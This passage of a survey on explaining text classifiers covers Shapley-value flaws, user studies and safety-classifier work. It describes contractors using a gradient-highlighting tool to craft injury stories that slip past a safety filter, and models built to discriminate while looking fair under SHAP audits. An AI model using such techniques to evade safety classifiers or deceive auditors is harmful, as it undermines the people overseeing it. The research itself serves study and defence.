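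The missing information is the interaction between the two tokens, which a separate number can express:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{dull}) - v(\text{full stop}) + v(\text{neither})$$

It is 0 for the first classifier, 2 for the second and −2 for the third. A text of 20 tokens has 190 such pairs, and three or more tokens can also interact, so a complete account soon becomes too long to read.

Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the Shapley values split the output equally among the features. This happens because the product is zero on average until every feature is known. In a two-feature model, inputs of 10 and 0.1 would both score 0.5, although one is a hundred times as large.

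### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Shapley's axioms determine how to divide credit only after someone has chosen the players, the units that receive it. Suppose a classifier reads a word and a pair of brackets, and the opening and closing brackets always occur together. Under SHAP's original definition, which uses the expected output given the visible tokens, seeing one bracket is as informative as seeing both. Let this expected output be 0 with nothing visible, 1 with only the word or only the brackets visible, and 4 with everything visible.

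| Players | Word | Brackets, in total |
|---|---|---|
| The word and the pair of brackets | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The word and each bracket separately | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Both rows use the same classifier and texts. The numbers are invented, but Kumar and colleagues proved that adding a redundant feature changes the other features' scores. They conclude that two auditors could get different figures for effectively the same model because they listed its features differently.

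Replacing hidden features without regard to the visible ones avoids this reliance on correlations, but it creates unnatural inputs that a developer can exploit. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on realistic data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations made the models look fair, so an auditor who relied on those explanations would wrongly predict how the models treat real people.

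Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise a broader objection. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. Their example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise.

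When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The values of features 2, 3 and 4 are together enough to guarantee this output, and changing any one of them flips it. Changing feature 1 has no effect, so it is irrelevant by their definition. But its exact Shapley value is the largest, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

Feature 1 gets this attribution because of its effect on other inputs. The average output over all 16 possible inputs is 3/16, and fixing feature 1 at 0 raises it to 3/8. The comma in the earlier SHAP example got its score of 0.2 in the same way.

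Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes/no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one by Shapley value for at least one of the 16 inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature came first for at least one. Across individual inputs, an irrelevant feature came first in only 0.16% of cases and outranked a relevant one in at most 10%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes/no features. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a relevant feature can also score exactly zero.

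In Marques-Silva and Huang's example, the value of 0.172 correctly describes how feature 1 shifts the average output as other features become known. It would be wrong only if read as the effect of changing feature 1 on this input. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that Shapley explanations are fundamentally flawed. Their count also gives equal weight to every possible function, whereas training favours some functions over others.

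Marques-Silva and Huang's definition of relevance would be hard to apply to text. Showing that two tokens of a six-token review guarantee its label would require considering every combination of the other four, or about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> texts with BERT's vocabulary. Most would be gibberish, but a single one with a different label would break the guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that logic-based explanations have the drawback of requiring a lot of computation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a measure that is consistent with their definition of relevance, but describes it as likely to be efficient only in some settings, such as decision trees.

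According to Kumar and colleagues, a Shapley value is a sensible measure of a feature's contribution when the model is additive and its features are independent. They advise using Shapley values only in such narrow settings, where their meaning is clear.

### What people conclude from explanations

The mathematical results apply to an ideal reader, who concludes from the scores only what they support. Kumar and colleagues review several studies of how people use explanations in practice. Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP library. Many misunderstood the SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues tested SHAP with users and found no evidence that it helped them judge whether predictions were correct.

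A simpler model can be easier for people to predict without making its errors easier to spot. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

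Expectations also affect how people read a list of important features. Passi and Jackson followed a corporate data science team and described a meeting in which managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics and may find things people don't know. By that reasoning, both expected and unexpected features can count in a model's favour. Similarly, one reader could dismiss a highlighted full stop as noise while another accepts it as a subtle pattern.

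These studies mostly used tabular data, and they tested different tools. Their results are consistent with a small text experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which students using Integrated Gradients identified planted words less than a third of the time.

### Finding texts that fool an injury classifier

Token scores can still help someone who checks each guess about the classifier immediately. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a model related to BERT, to detect story continuations in which a character gets injured. They intended the classifier to filter a story generator's output, and treated every injury it missed as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure. They used adversarial training, which meant paying contractors to write passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss, then training it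 on those passages.

The contractors eventually got a tool with two features. It highlighted in yellow the tokens with the longest gradients, which is neither Integrated Gradients nor SHAP. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool also listed plausible replacements from a second language model, sorted by how far each would lower the classifier's injury score. A smaller experiment measured the average time to find one successful passage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

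| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% before adversarial training and by 41% after it. Contractors also reported that the task was much more frustrating without the tool. This is good evidence that the tool as a whole worked.

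The experiment is weaker evidence for token scores, because no group saw only the highlighting. The sorted replacements may account for most of the saving. The tool sorted them by running the classifier on edited texts, which is the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The highlighting only had to suggest where to click, and a wrong suggestion did little harm because the contractor saw the new score immediately.

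Even so, attribution methods rarely have practical successes of this kind. One general criticism is that a heatmap only describes how a classifier handles a text the developer already has. Sorting such texts by the classifier's output and looking for what they have in common might reveal as much, but Ziegler and colleagues didn't compare their tool with that approach. Their contractors worked by editing existing passages, so the results also don't show that highlighting helps people discover entirely new kinds of failure.

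Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool but didn't measurably change its performance on ordinary passages. At the strict thresholds the researchers chose, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious passages both before and after all the adversarial training. Some failures remained subtle. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character insists on being fine, and only the remark that a hand was the "only one" reveals the injury. No single word names an injury, so a heatmap would have been little help to a reader.

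### Marking the unsafe words in a prompt

The prompt-safety network that Islam and Surdeanu trained to mark the relevant words has two outputs, one that labels the whole prompt as safe or unsafe and one that labels each word. They compared its highlighted words with those from SHAP and LIME, and with a network trained only to label words. The table gives F1 scores for finding unsafe words, using the large version of each model and training and test prompts from the same dataset:

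| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Word labels only | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 31.7 | 45.9 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 33.4 | 39.9 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| ToxicChat | 17.7 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 66.0 |

The gap is large, but it measures plausibility. The reference word labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which had to explain both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu kept its labels only if it rejected the false premise, and report that the labels agree well with human judgement. The joint network learned from labels produced this way, but SHAP explained a different classifier, which had never seen a word label. SHAP could therefore score lower for correctly highlighting punctuation that this classifier used.

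Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness separately, by masking the words that their network marked as unsafe with the most confidence. Masking three words lowered the F1 score for whole prompts from 87.8 to 37.8 on AEGIS2.0, but only from 88.0 to 77.7 on WildGuardMix. The large drop on AEGIS2.0 is evidence that the network uses the marked words. But a prompt such as "How to kill someone?" is no longer clearly unsafe without "kill", so any competent classifier should change its answer. The test didn't include SHAP or randomly chosen words, and it can't show which method better explains a given classifier.

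Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) report results in *DMDINTEL* where the two kinds of test disagree. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models as classifiers and asked GPT-4.1 to rank the important words in each text, leaving out common function words. Their own method, which ranks tokens by how they change the network's internal vectors, recovered 64% of the listed words in hateful posts with Qwen, compared with 60% for Integrated Gradients. But masking each method's top tokens reduced Qwen's accuracy by 57% with Integrated Gradients and by 44% with their method, so the highlights that agreed less with GPT-4.1 had more effect on the classifier.
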